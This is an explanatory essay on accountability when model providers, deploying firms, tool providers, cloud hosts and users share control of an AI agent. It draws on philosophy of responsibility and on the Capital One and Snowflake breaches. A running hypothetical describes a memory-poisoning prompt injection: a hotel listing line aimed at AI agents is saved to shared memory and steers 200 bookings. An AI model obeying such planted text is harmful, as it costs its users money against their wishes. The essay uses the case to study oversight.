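# Who is accountable for overseeing an AI agent that several parties control

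## Which parts does a running AI agent have, and who controls them?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, a search service or a payment form. An agent can book a hotel in Lisbon rather than just describe it, as a chatbot would. People and businesses use agents for tasks such as reconciling invoices, comparing energy plans and answering customers, and many agents keep working after the person who set the task has closed the computer.

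*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) observes that one party rarely controls all the components that jointly govern an agent's behaviour. A model provider trains the model and usually serves it over the internet. A deploying firm builds a product on the model or uses it in its own business. Tool providers run the services the agent calls, and end users give it tasks, often with access to their own accounts. The paper adds another party, the cloud company whose computers host the software. If the agent does damage, several organisations can each point to a part they did not control, so assigning responsibility for oversight has to start with establishing which of them were able to oversee the agent.

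### One task, from instruction to log entry

A hypothetical travel company offers its customers a booking agent. The company rents the model from a model provider and wrote the software around it. It keeps the agent's memory in its own database, on servers rented from a cloud company, and gets hotel offers from another business's listing service. Customers connect their mailboxes and payment cards, and each sets a limit below which the agent may pay without asking again. One customer types a request for a quiet hotel in Lisbon for a week in May, for no more than €1,000.

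The request first reaches the agent software, the program around the model, which engineers often call a harness or scaffold. It builds the model's instructions, passes on its tool calls and applies limits. Here, before the model starts its first reply, the software combines the company's standing instructions, the customer's request, a list of available tools and some notes from memory into one long text. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous conference submission, traces the behaviour of such a system to four sources: the trainer who produced the model's weights (the numbers set during training), the host's system instructions, the developer's prompt and the user's words.

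The software sends this text to the model provider's servers, which send text back. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says in its documentation page *How tool use works* that "the model never runs anything on its own". The model outputs a structured request, and either the deploying firm's code or Anthropic's servers carry out the operation. The model also retains nothing between calls. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, describes these exchanges as stateless, so the software has to resend everything relevant each time. He adds that however inappropriate a reply is, the software around the model determines whether it has any effect, and he bases a theory of responsibility on this point.

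In the booking case, the model's first reply is a tool call, a request in a fixed format to search the listing service by city, dates and price. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the deploying firm's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's infrastructure. The hotel search is a client tool because the travel company's code makes the call, but the results come from a third business, which in turn gets its content from whoever wrote the listings. The software adds the results to the conversation as text and calls the model again.

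This loop is much the same across products. According to Nous Research's documentation for its Hermes agent, the software runs any tool calls in a reply, appends the results and repeats the loop. If the reply contains final text instead, the software saves the session and returns the answer. For the Lisbon trip, a later round ends in a request to book and pay. The software can do this because the customer has granted access rights, meaning the passwords, tokens and permissions that let an agent act on an account.

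The software keeps two kinds of record, a memory and a log. The model may output a request to save a note, such as that this customer likes quiet rooms or that a certain hotel confirms slowly, and the software writes the note to memory for later sessions. It also logs what the agent received, what the model returned and what happened next. The same words can appear in both records, but a log entry has no effect until somebody reads it, whereas a note in memory can go back into the model's instructions without anyone having looked at it.

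### Three ways of dividing the runtime

An agent's runtime is everything that operates while the agent runs, and companies divide it in many ways. The table covers three common arrangements. "Read" means inspecting a part's contents, "change" means altering them, and "off" means stopping the part or cutting the agent's connection to it. The last column covers a user who locally runs an open-weight model, which is one whose weights anyone can download.

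| Part | Agent run wholly by the model provider | Firm's agent on a rented model | Open-weight agent on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Read, change, off: provider | Read, change: provider. Off: provider; firm can stop calling it | Read, change, off: user |
| Agent software | Read, change: provider. Off: provider; user can stop a task | Read, change, off: firm | Read, change, off: user |
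| Memory | Read, change, off: provider; user through settings | Read, change, off: firm. Provider receives any notes that enter a call | Read, change, off: user |
| Tools | Provider's browser: provider does all three. Websites: their owners, who can refuse the agent. Off: user can also block a site | Read, change: tool provider. Off: tool provider; firm can disconnect it | Local tools: user does all three. Outside services: their owners; user can disconnect them |
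| Access rights | Read: provider's systems hold the signed-in session. Change, off: user and the company behind the account | Read: firm, which stores the tokens. Change, off: user, firm and the company behind the account | Read: user. Change, off: user and the company behind the account |
| Logs | Read: provider; user sees a trace of actions. Change, off: provider | Firm, model provider and tool provider each do all three for their own records | Read, change, off: user. Outside services keep their own records |
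| Hosting | Read, change, off: provider | Agent software: firm and its cloud company. Model: provider | Read, change, off: user |

The cloud browser in OpenAI's ChatGPT Work is a provider-run agent. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it works on a separate computer in the cloud and can continue after the user has turned off their phone. The user can take over the browser, and the agent asks for confirmation before a booking or payment and, by default, before opening a new website. OpenAI states that the model cannot see the username and password typed into the secure sign-in form. However, the signed-in session lasts into future tasks until it expires or the user clears that site's data, so stopping a task does not remove the agent's access. Memory in provider-run products can also be on before the user has made any decision about it. According to Anthropic's *Claude's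 memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, memory is on by default for individual plans, with controls in the settings. In organisations, administrators decide whether it is available, and each member then has to turn it on.

A firm that rents a model can also rent the software and computers that run the agent. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes two products. One gives direct access to the model, for firms that write their own agent loop, and the middle column of the table covers that case. The firm keeps the memory there, because its own application carries out the file operations that the model requests through Anthropic's memory tool, on storage the firm chooses. With the other product, Managed Agents, Anthropic supplies the agent software and, unless the firm opts to host it, the computers too. The firm still specifies the model, the instructions and the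 tools, and it can interrupt a run. But Anthropic's service keeps the history of events, which the firm can fetch in full, and transcripts persist until the firm deletes them. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* also describes a record of which agent and session produced each memory, and a way to return to an earlier version. A purchasing decision can thus move the agent software, the hosting and most of the log from one company to another without the end customer noticing.

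OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, comes closest to giving one person control of every part. According to OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk*, sessions, memory files and settings stay on the host machine. With a local model, the prompts stay there too, although messages sent through Slack or WhatsApp still pass through those companies' servers. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes memory as plain text files with "no hidden state". The user can therefore inspect nearly everything, but has nobody to share that work with. Keeping the files on the user's computer also doesn't restrict what the agent can do. Unless the user turns on sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed area, the agent can reach files outside its working folder. A note in memory that reads "ask before paying" instructs the model but doesn't block payments, so OpenClaw's developers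 point users to approval settings for firm limits.

### How deployed agents differ

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest survey of products on the market, covering 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. Twelve were chat products, thirteen were platforms for automating business tasks and five worked mainly through a browser. Only the frontier laboratories and Chinese developers ran their own models; most agents relied mainly on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Twenty-three were fully closed, so outsiders could not read even the agent software.

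Three case studies in the AI Agent Index show how the division of control varies between agents. With ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI controls the model and the agent software and can see the environment they run in. The Index's *ChatGPT Agent* card also records a visible trace of the agent's actions and a way to pause or stop it at any time. Comet, a browser from the search company Perplexity, has direct access to the environment it acts in, but after a user sends a request, there is little chance to intervene before the agent finishes. HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses create agents from templates, using OpenAI's models. By default, these agents need approval before they act, but those that start automatically can run in the background without it. The platform cannot foresee every use, and the business using it cannot inspect how the model behaves. Staufer and colleagues write that "neither fully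 controls or has visibility into the other's contribution".

The means of stopping and monitoring an agent vary as much as ownership does. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop. Four (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) had none on record, although they act autonomously, and on some business platforms the only choice was to halt every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. Ten products displayed a detailed trace of the agent's actions and reasoning, and six gave a summary of the reasoning. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they hit a limit. These counts come from public documents, not product tests, and only four developers sent substantive corrections. Some agents may therefore have undocumented stop controls, but these would be of little use to a business choosing an agent or a customer trying to halt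 one quickly.

### Seeing, judging, stopping and correcting

Overseeing an agent consists of four tasks. The first is seeing what the agent does, which requires access to its logs and often its memory. The second is judging whether its actions are safe and match what the user wanted. The third is stopping the agent by interrupting a run, disabling a tool or withdrawing access rights. Sometimes all three are needed, because halting the model does not cancel a payment that has already gone out. The fourth is correcting the cause of an error by changing the part that produced it, for example by deleting a false note, rewriting an instruction or retraining a model.

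Seeing needs the "read" permission in the table, stopping needs "off" and correcting needs "change", but judging does not match any of the permissions. A model provider may process the full text of a booking request without being able to tell whether a note about a hotel is true. The customer knows what kind of hotel would do, but has never seen the note. Giving one party more data helps with judging only if that party also knows what the data should look like.

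Control over a part is the practical ability to read it, change it or switch it off. Accountability is an obligation to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is a legal obligation to pay for or repair a harm. The same party often has all three, but a company can be liable for a loss that began in a part it could not change, or control a part without anyone asking it to explain its conduct.

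### Two hundred bad bookings

Suppose a seller on the listing service adds a line for AI agents to a hotel description. The line presents the seller's prepaid rate as the best choice for every trip. The travel company's agent fetches the listing during an ordinary search. The model outputs a request to save the line as a fact about hotels, and the agent software writes it to a part of memory that all customers' sessions share.

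Some weeks later, customers begin asking for trips to which the note seems relevant. The software loads the note into the model's instructions, and the agent books non-refundable rooms that do not fit what the customers asked for. The bookings stay within the limits the customers set, so no confirmation request appears. By the time the complaints form a pattern, 200 customers have lost €1,000 each, or €200,000 in all. The attack on the agent's memory needed no further action from the attacker.

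The model provider controlled the model and received the false note in each of these calls, among a great many other words. The travel company controlled the agent software, the memory and its own log, and its staff could have read the note on any day and deleted it. The listing service hosted the text that started the problem and could have removed it, but could not see what the agent had saved. The cloud company kept the servers running. The customers controlled the cards and mailboxes and could have set lower limits or withdrawn access, but they could not inspect the memory they shared with strangers. The seller who wrote the line is the obvious wrongdoer but may be impossible to find.

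In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper from the time of GPT-4, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagined a milder case in which a user asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made the model more reliable, the deploying firm could have required approval, the user could have withheld purchasing authority, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Each can therefore blame the others. The roles also overlap. When a developer builds a scheduling assistant on OpenAI's model and infrastructure, the white paper counts OpenAI as the model developer, and OpenAI and that developer jointly as the deployer. Shavit and colleagues held that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, but made no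 firm recommendation about which one. On their principle somebody has to answer for the €200,000, but knowing who held which part is not enough for the customers to know whom to ask.

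## Why is it hard to hold anyone to account when many parties contribute?

The customers' difficulty is much older than AI agents. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described it in government and called it the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute to a policy in different ways, so it is hard to say that any one of them is morally responsible for it. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or by holding the whole group responsible, but Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official's acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome, and whether the official acted willingly. Officials make excuses on both points, such as that someone else would have done the same or that nobody told them.

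The parties that control an AI agent don't even share a hierarchy. In the booking example, the model provider, the travel company and the listing service have no common superior who could answer for all of them.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem of many hands into computing in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three were bugs, which developers can pass off as unavoidable, the habit of blaming the computer as if it were a moral actor, and companies' ownership of software without liability for it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, later revisited all four for machine learning. One of her original examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. According to *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), a software error made the machine report that it had not delivered a dose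 when it had, so technicians delivered more. Everyone from programmers to executives had some part in the machine, which obscured the responsibility of key individuals. In the booking case, the travel company could likewise say that all models make mistakes, or that the agent picked the rooms, and the model provider's terms might exclude liability for such losses.

Being responsible is also different from having to answer to somebody. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever can question the actor, judge it and impose consequences. In an earlier handbook chapter, Bovens (2005) says the actor can be a person or an agency, and the forum can be anything from one official body to the general public. Several such relationships exist while an agent runs. The travel company answers to its customers,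 and the model provider answers to the travel company for the service it sold. But a customer has no standing to question the model provider, and no forum in the example covers everything from the seller's listing to the payment.

### A responsible group without a responsible member

*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart, 2015), as quoted in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review, defines the problem strictly. It arises when "the collective can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome" but none of the individuals in it can. This excludes cases where one member is at fault, even if finding that member takes a long time, and cases of bad luck, where even the group did nothing wrong. With an AI agent, the members are mostly companies, and the same problem can recur among each company's staff.

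The companies behind an agent may not form a group that anyone could hold responsible. The book distinguishes organised groups and people engaged in joint action from "occasional collections", whose members have no common aim but could reasonably be expected to organise to prevent a harm. Its case study is a manure processing facility in the Netherlands, in which farmers, agricultural organisations, a ministry and the European Community all had roles. The companies in the booking example are at most an occasional collection. The travel company has contracts with the others, but the listing service may never have heard of the model provider. Anyone who blames them as a group therefore has to show that they should have organised to decide who would check what the agent saved.

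*Gone with the Wind*, an article on contamination by genetically modified crops, lists five conditions for blaming a single party: freedom of action, capacity, foreseeability, wrongdoing and causality. Freedom and capacity together amount to control, so blaming a party requires showing that it contributed to the harm, knew or could have foreseen what would happen, could have acted otherwise, and did something wrong. A company that meets three of these four conditions can still escape blame by disputing the fourth, and when the runtime is divided among several parties, nearly every one of them has a condition to dispute.

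| Party | Condition it can dispute | What would test its claim |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Knowledge: the false note looked like any other text in the calls | Whether its own monitoring had flagged the note |
| Travel company | Wrongdoing: it stored notes the way other firms do | What other firms did, and whether anyone had warned it |
| Listing service | Control: it could not see or edit the agent's memory | Whether it could have screened listings for text aimed at agents |
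| Cloud company | Causal contribution: its servers would have run any software | Whether it had also sold a security service for the agent |
| Customers | Knowledge: they did not know that they shared a memory | What the travel company told them when they set their limits |

All five of these defences could be true at once. In a teaching example from TU Delft's *The Problem of Many Hands*, a new material becomes carcinogenic when it touches washing powder, and an employee develops cancer and dies. Four people's actions together led to the death, but according to the course, none of the four is responsible for it.

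### How far a company can see along the chain

Ignorance becomes a more believable excuse as the chain of suppliers grows. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that earlier work on many hands pictured one organisation assembling a product, perhaps with some components from elsewhere. Today the components are often services that their suppliers still control after the product is in use. Even a home thermostat can depend on data from a national weather service, which takes readings from thermometers that other people own. A company may understand little about suppliers only one or two steps away, a limit the paper calls the accountability horizon. In the booking case, the travel company deals with the listing service but not with the sellers, and the model provider deals with neither. The chains also keep changing, so an investigator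 who arrives weeks later may find different suppliers.

Some of this ignorance is convenient. Cobbe and colleagues describe providers who arrange their supply chains to keep control and commercial advantage while reducing their legal risk. Sellers of AI services typically do little or nothing to check who their customers are or what they intend. A company that could have checked but chose not to has a weaker claim to innocence than one that had no way to check, even though both can truthfully say they did not know.

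A reviewer on Jotwell, a legal scholarship review site, credits the paper by Cobbe and colleagues with overturning the assumption in most proposed rules for algorithms that some entity has enough control for regulators to target it. The reviewer reads the paper as showing that often no single entity can legitimately be held accountable. Cobbe and colleagues more cautiously say that one organisation may still be the right one to hold to account, but that identifying it has become much harder.

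### Blame for the nearest person

Meanwhile, the public often finds someone to blame. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had limited control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the operators, misled by their other readings, shut off the backup pumps. Plant managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose repair set off the accident. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on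 human error. After a Volvo running Uber's self-driving system killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault and that the backup driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's own safety features were disabled while Uber's system was driving.

The Therac-25 technicians were not blamed in this way. Elish notes that their accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already found the manufacturer at fault. Early publicity therefore seems to matter as much as the division of control. Elish studies public blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability, and a handful of well-known accidents cannot show how common the pattern is. Still, when an AI agent makes a mistake, the end user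 is often an obvious person to blame. The travel company could truthfully say that all 200 payments stayed within a limit the customer had chosen, but that would not explain why the agent picked those rooms.

### Do learning machines leave a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed for what a machine does, even when one person builds and operates it alone. People have traditionally held the manufacturer or operator responsible. Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this stops being fair once the machine learns, because nobody can predict its behaviour, even in principle. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

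Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that responsibility gaps are common or especially worrying. He imagines an engineer who designs, programs and operates an autonomous vehicle by herself and makes no effort to anticipate the risks. The vehicle injures some bystanders. She could not have predicted that particular mistake, but she is to blame because she took no care. People who believe in these gaps could insist that a machine's autonomy excuses even carelessness, which Königs finds extremely implausible. Otherwise they have to accept that gaps arise only where everyone took due care, and then say which situations those are. Limiting gaps to those situations also answers the fear that they would encourage recklessness, since careless people would still face blame, claims for damages and punishment.

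Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) denies that the technology creates a responsibility gap. As Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) presents the argument, a human is responsible if we can trace the harm to them; if we can't, and machines are not fit objects of blame, then it was a mistake to demand a culprit and no responsibility is missing. According to *Diffused responsibility*, an article on AI in medicine, Tigard also gives the example of pet owners, who answer for the damage their animals do even though they don't directly control them.

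Critics have attacked both positions. Königs maintains that even a real gap need not trouble us much, but Champagne (2025) replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that whoever admits the gap has admitted a problem. Tigard suggests that we can repair mismatches by acting against designers, programmers or users afterwards. *Mele's Digital Zygote* questions how anyone could make sure that such measures track the harm a neural network did, when its workings are so opaque. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant agree with Tigard that a shortage of knowledge or control cannot by itself leave nobody responsible, because people hold one another responsible all the time despite patchy knowledge and control. But they think he never properly explains what justifies the practice, which they defend on the grounds that holding people responsible helps to make them more responsible. Kiener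 (2025) goes further and argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm.

Königs has the stronger argument about a single engineer. If a travel company knows that text in a listing can steer its agent, it cannot excuse itself by saying that it did not foresee which listing would do so. His argument is weaker where control is divided, a problem he sets aside, though he expects some of his findings to carry over. The single engineer was responsible for all the care owed to bystanders. When companies share an agent, each can look after its own part while nobody checks what passes between the parts, and we can call one of them careless only if checking was its job. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap in AI reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether a group can itself be responsible.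 That seems right for agents in a divided runtime, because the hardest cases come from how companies divided the work.

### Missing responsibility or missing evidence?

Thompson held that it is hard "even in principle" to identify the people to blame for what a government does. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) consider such conclusions too quick. In another paper, they distinguish a responsibility void, in which no individual is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. For instance, the listing service might be responsible for the seller's text appearing on its site, and the travel company for the text staying in memory for weeks. Customers may then have to pursue both companies to recover a single loss.

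In other cases, the only obstacle may be a lack of evidence about who is responsible. In *Moral Responsibility and Mechanism Design*, a research project on many hands, van Hees assumes that particular individuals are responsible but that others cannot easily identify them because information is scarce and expensive to gather. The project looks for a procedure that would reveal the truth. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes splitting the concept of a responsibility gap along similar lines, into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

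Changing the booking case helps to tell these possibilities apart. Suppose an engineer at the travel company had warned by email that a listing could plant a note in the shared memory, and a manager shelved the warning. The company is then to blame, but the customers don't know this because they have not seen the email. Now suppose the email comes out and the company admits its fault, but a lawyer would cost each customer more than the €1,000 at stake and no regulator takes up the case. The customers then know who is responsible but lack a forum, in Bovens's sense, that can impose consequences.

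Suppose, finally, that nobody ignored a warning. The travel company relied on the listing service to screen its listings, the listing service assumed that firms with agents filtered whatever they fetched, and the model provider had trained its model to resist stray instructions as well as anyone could. If all of this was reasonable, and no rule or contract required anyone to check the saved notes, even complete logs would show only that each company did its own job. The case fits van de Poel's definition because no single company is at fault, though one might still fault the three together for never settling who would check.

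The term "many hands" thus covers both cases where nobody is responsible and cases where nobody can prove who is. The philosophers in this dispute reason mostly from invented cases, so they cannot say how often each occurs. Cases where nobody is responsible are probably rarer, because they depend on every company's assumption being reasonable, and those assumptions become harder to defend after the first publicised attack. When such cases do occur, it is because nobody had the relevant duty, and somebody can assign that duty in advance.

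### Duties that do not wait for blame

In the opening chapter of *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, Van de Poel separates responsibility for the past from responsibility for the future. We may ask a party to account for what it did, blame it, or require it to repair the damage. A party can also have a forward-looking obligation to make sure something happens, as when someone is responsible for the safety of a train's passengers before the train leaves. Van de Poel also counts as forward-looking the virtue of taking on responsibilities without waiting for others to impose them.

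Legislators or contracting companies can assign obligations for the future without first finding anyone at fault. *Justifying the More Restrictive Alternative*, an article on antibiotic resistance, requires only that a party's actions can be expected to affect the outcome, that the party knows this, and that it is able to do better. On that basis, a government could tax farmers' use of antibiotics without tracing any resistant infection to a particular farm. It could also require the travel company to review new notes in the shared memory, regardless of who was to blame for the 200 bookings, because the company can read and delete those notes.

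Assigning the duty also makes it easier to blame someone after the next failure. Blame requires wrongdoing, and according to *The Food Warden*, an article on synthetic biology, that wrongdoing may be a failure to fulfill a forward-looking responsibility. Van de Poel's example is a shipping company that is to blame for a disaster because it neglected its responsibility for qualified staff, good equipment and inspections. Similarly, a travel company with a duty to review saved notes could no longer defend itself by saying it had trusted the listing service to screen the text.

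The wording of the obligation matters too. *The Food Warden* borrows the philosopher Robert Goodin's distinction between duties, which prescribe a defined action, and responsibilities, which prescribe an outcome. An instruction to read every new note within a day is a duty. An outsider can easily check whether the company complied, but an employee could read the false note about prepaid rates and see nothing wrong. An instruction to keep false notes out of the memory is a responsibility. It aims at what the customers need, but a company could take great care and still fail.

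Someone must still decide who should have the obligation. Van de Poel's book suggests one approach, which is to give it to the party best placed to bring about the desired result. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this party might do more good with its time elsewhere. For example, a model provider may be very good at spotting hidden instructions, but its staff can't improve the model for everyone else while they are checking one travel company's notes. The book also proposes involving people in designing a fair procedure for distributing responsibilities, but the reviewer doubts that people with different moral theories would agree on what is fair. Companies that share an agent also have a financial reason to disagree, since each saves money if another does the work.

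## What did cloud breaches show about splitting security duties?

Cloud companies and their customers have divided security duties for well over a decade. A cloud company rents out computers, storage and software over the internet. It publishes a shared responsibility model, which sets out the security tasks it handles and those it leaves to the customer. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, calls its own share "security of the cloud" and the customer's share "security in the cloud".

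How a cloud company and its customer split security duties depends on the product. If a bank rents a bare server from Amazon, Amazon guards the building, maintains the hardware and keeps the bank's data separate from other customers' data. The bank has to update the operating system, set the firewall and decide which people and programs may read which files. If the bank instead buys a finished service, such as a database that staff use through a browser, the cloud company also maintains the operating system and the database software. The bank is still responsible for its data, its user accounts and deciding who may do what.

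In principle, this solves much of the problem of many hands, because someone is responsible for each task before anything goes wrong. It also gives most tasks to a party that can do them. A bank can't inspect the locks on Amazon's buildings, and Amazon can't know which of the bank's employees need to see loan applications. But the cloud company writes the list of duties. Two large breaches, at the bank Capital One in 2019 and among customers of the data company Snowflake in 2024, led to disputes over whether that list settles who is at fault.

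### Capital One's settings and Amazon's metadata service

In July 2019, US authorities arrested a former Amazon employee and charged her with stealing more than 100 million credit applications from Capital One, which ran part of its operations on Amazon's cloud. Krebs on Security, a news site about computer crime, worked out the method from interviews with almost a dozen experts, one of whom knew details of the investigation.

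Capital One protected its web applications with ModSecurity, an open-source firewall that inspects incoming requests. The bank had misconfigured it, so the intruder could make it relay her requests to the metadata service inside Amazon's platform, an attack known as server-side request forgery. The metadata service gives each rented server temporary credentials for other parts of the cloud. It handled the firewall's requests like those from any of the bank's servers and returned the credentials, which gave them to the intruder.

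The customer attaches a set of permissions, called an access role, to the server, and this role determines what such credentials can open. Capital One had given its firewall a role that could list and read the files in the company's storage areas. A firewall has little reason to read credit applications, and with a narrower role the same trick would probably have gained the intruder very little.

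Under the shared responsibility model, both the firewall and the role belonged to the customer. Amazon made the same argument to Krebs on Security, blaming the misconfigured firewall and "not the underlying infrastructure". It also named services that could have helped, most of which were optional extras. One finds excessive permissions, and another flags unusually large data transfers.

Evan Johnson, who managed product security at the internet company Cloudflare, thought Amazon had neglected its part. He wrote that the attack was common and well known, yet Amazon's platform had no built-in protection against it. Google's cloud already required extra identifying information in every request to its metadata service. Amazon could have done the same, although Johnson conceded that the change might break software customers had built. He also doubted that non-specialists would find the danger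 in any list of critical settings.

Amazon's defence and Johnson's criticism can both be right. Capital One made the configuration mistakes, but only Amazon could change how the metadata service answered requests. In November 2019, Amazon released a second version of the service. It requires a program to first ask for a session token, using a type of request that a misconfigured firewall usually won't pass on, and then include the token in each later request. Amazon left the old version running too, so customers got the full benefit only if they turned it off. Around 2024, Amazon began making the new version the default on newly released server types.

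In August 2020, the US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), fined Capital One $80 million for failures that began before the attack. It said the bank had not established effective ways of assessing risk before moving significant operations to the public cloud, and had not corrected the deficiencies in good time (OCC, 2020). It counted the bank's repair work and its notification of customers in the bank's favour. The bank was still responsible for assessing risk when it rented Amazon's computers, and the penalty rested on that duty, so the OCC did not have to decide how much Amazon was to blame for the theft.

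Consumers sued both Capital One and Amazon. On 18 September 2020 a federal judge in Virginia rejected most of the companies' arguments for dismissing the case. According to Mealey's (2020), a legal news service, claims of negligence, breach of contract and unjust enrichment could proceed, in part or in full, against both companies under the laws of six states. The consumers had dealt with the bank, not with its cloud provider, and Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can't Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack* (2020) singled out this indirect relationship as the interesting part of the case. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim, so the ruling did not find anyone at fault. The article's opening line, that Amazon "can't avoid liability", therefore overstates the ruling.

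The US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021) shows that Amazon was still a defendant the following spring, when it joined Capital One's successful request for Virginia law to govern several of the claims. Capital One later agreed to pay $190 million in a settlement that also ended the consumers' claims against Amazon. Neither company admitted fault, and the court gave its final approval in 2022. No trial decided whether Amazon should have changed its metadata service sooner.

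### Snowflake's optional second factor

Snowflake's customers store and analyse business data on its platform. In April 2024, an extortion group began to target their accounts, using genuine usernames and passwords. Malware had collected the passwords from computers Snowflake did not own, according to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated and found that the thieves had not exploited a flaw in the platform, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported.

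Mandiant, quoted by TechTarget, found that the affected accounts did not require multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as the password. In many cases, the passwords had not changed for up to four years. The customers also had not limited sign-ins to trusted network locations.

Mandiant and Snowflake notified about 165 organisations that they were potentially exposed. Some later accounts treat this figure as the number of organisations that had data stolen, which Mandiant's wording does not support. For instance, Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025) refers to "at least 165" organisations whose data criminals stole.

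Several parties could have added a second factor to make the thefts harder. An employee could turn it on for her own account. A customer could send its staff through single sign-on, in which the customer's own identity system checks them, and require the second factor there. But administrators apparently could not require it for people who signed in to Snowflake directly. ITPro's *New Snowflake security policies mean admins can now enforce mandatory MFA* reports that Snowflake gave them this power two months after the breach. Snowflake itself could have required a second factor from everyone, but in June 2024 it was still "developing a plan to require" one, according to CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says*.

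Customers were responsible for their user accounts, but that is a weaker defence for Snowflake because it had built the sign-in page and decided what an administrator could enforce there. Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, blamed both sides in a letter (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2024). They wrote that the customers' lapses seemed to reflect gross negligence, and asked Snowflake why it had not enforced a second factor or detected the thefts in time to prevent them. The question about detection is fair because each customer could watch only its own account, while Snowflake was in a position to notice similar sign-ins across many.

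Snowflake took much longer to change the rule than to announce the change. It made the second factor the default in new accounts from October 2024 and planned to block password-only sign-ins for all users by November 2025, but later moved the final deadline to August 2026 and then to October 2026. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* attributes the last change to feedback from customers, who found the milestones too complex. Trial and "reader" accounts remain exempt. In February 2026, the company introduced a tool that finds users who don't comply and, according to Snowflake's *Strong Authentication Hub (Preview)* (2026), lets customers extend deadlines.

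The last phase did arrive. Keboola, a data company that builds on Snowflake, warned its customers in a notice titled *Action Required* that the rollout would start on 7 September 2026 and that older connections still using passwords would stop working. The change took about two and a half years from the first thefts to the end of the timetable.

### The Snowflake lawsuits

People whose data was stolen sued Snowflake and its customers in courts across the country, and in October 2024 a panel of federal judges sent the cases to a single court in Montana. The breaches allegedly exposed the personal information of more than 500 million people, according to the US District Court for the District of Montana's *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation*. Cloud companies normally cite the shared responsibility model to show which tasks were not theirs, but the plaintiffs use it against Snowflake.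 They allege that because Snowflake operates under such a model, it is jointly responsible with its corporate clients for protecting the data those clients stored.

Snowflake replied that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning the right to bring the case. According to the summary of its defences in the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Order Denying Remand* (2025), Snowflake disputed that the plaintiffs had suffered a real injury, that the injury could be traced to Snowflake and that a court could remedy it. Snowflake also argued that they had not stated a claim for negligence. The traceability argument is a legal version of an excuse familiar from the problem of many hands, that the harm came through somebody else's part.

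Judge Brian Morris largely rejected these arguments in rulings on 28 and 29 October 2025. He held that the consumers had shown enough to establish standing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025). They had argued that the breach would not have happened if Snowflake's clients had used multi-factor authentication, a setting that Snowflake allegedly advertised. MLex's *US data breach lawsuits against Snowflake, Ticketmaster move forward* (2025) reports that claims under consumer and privacy statutes in California, Montana and Massachusetts could proceed. Parents and students from the Los Angeles school district could also pursue negligence claims.

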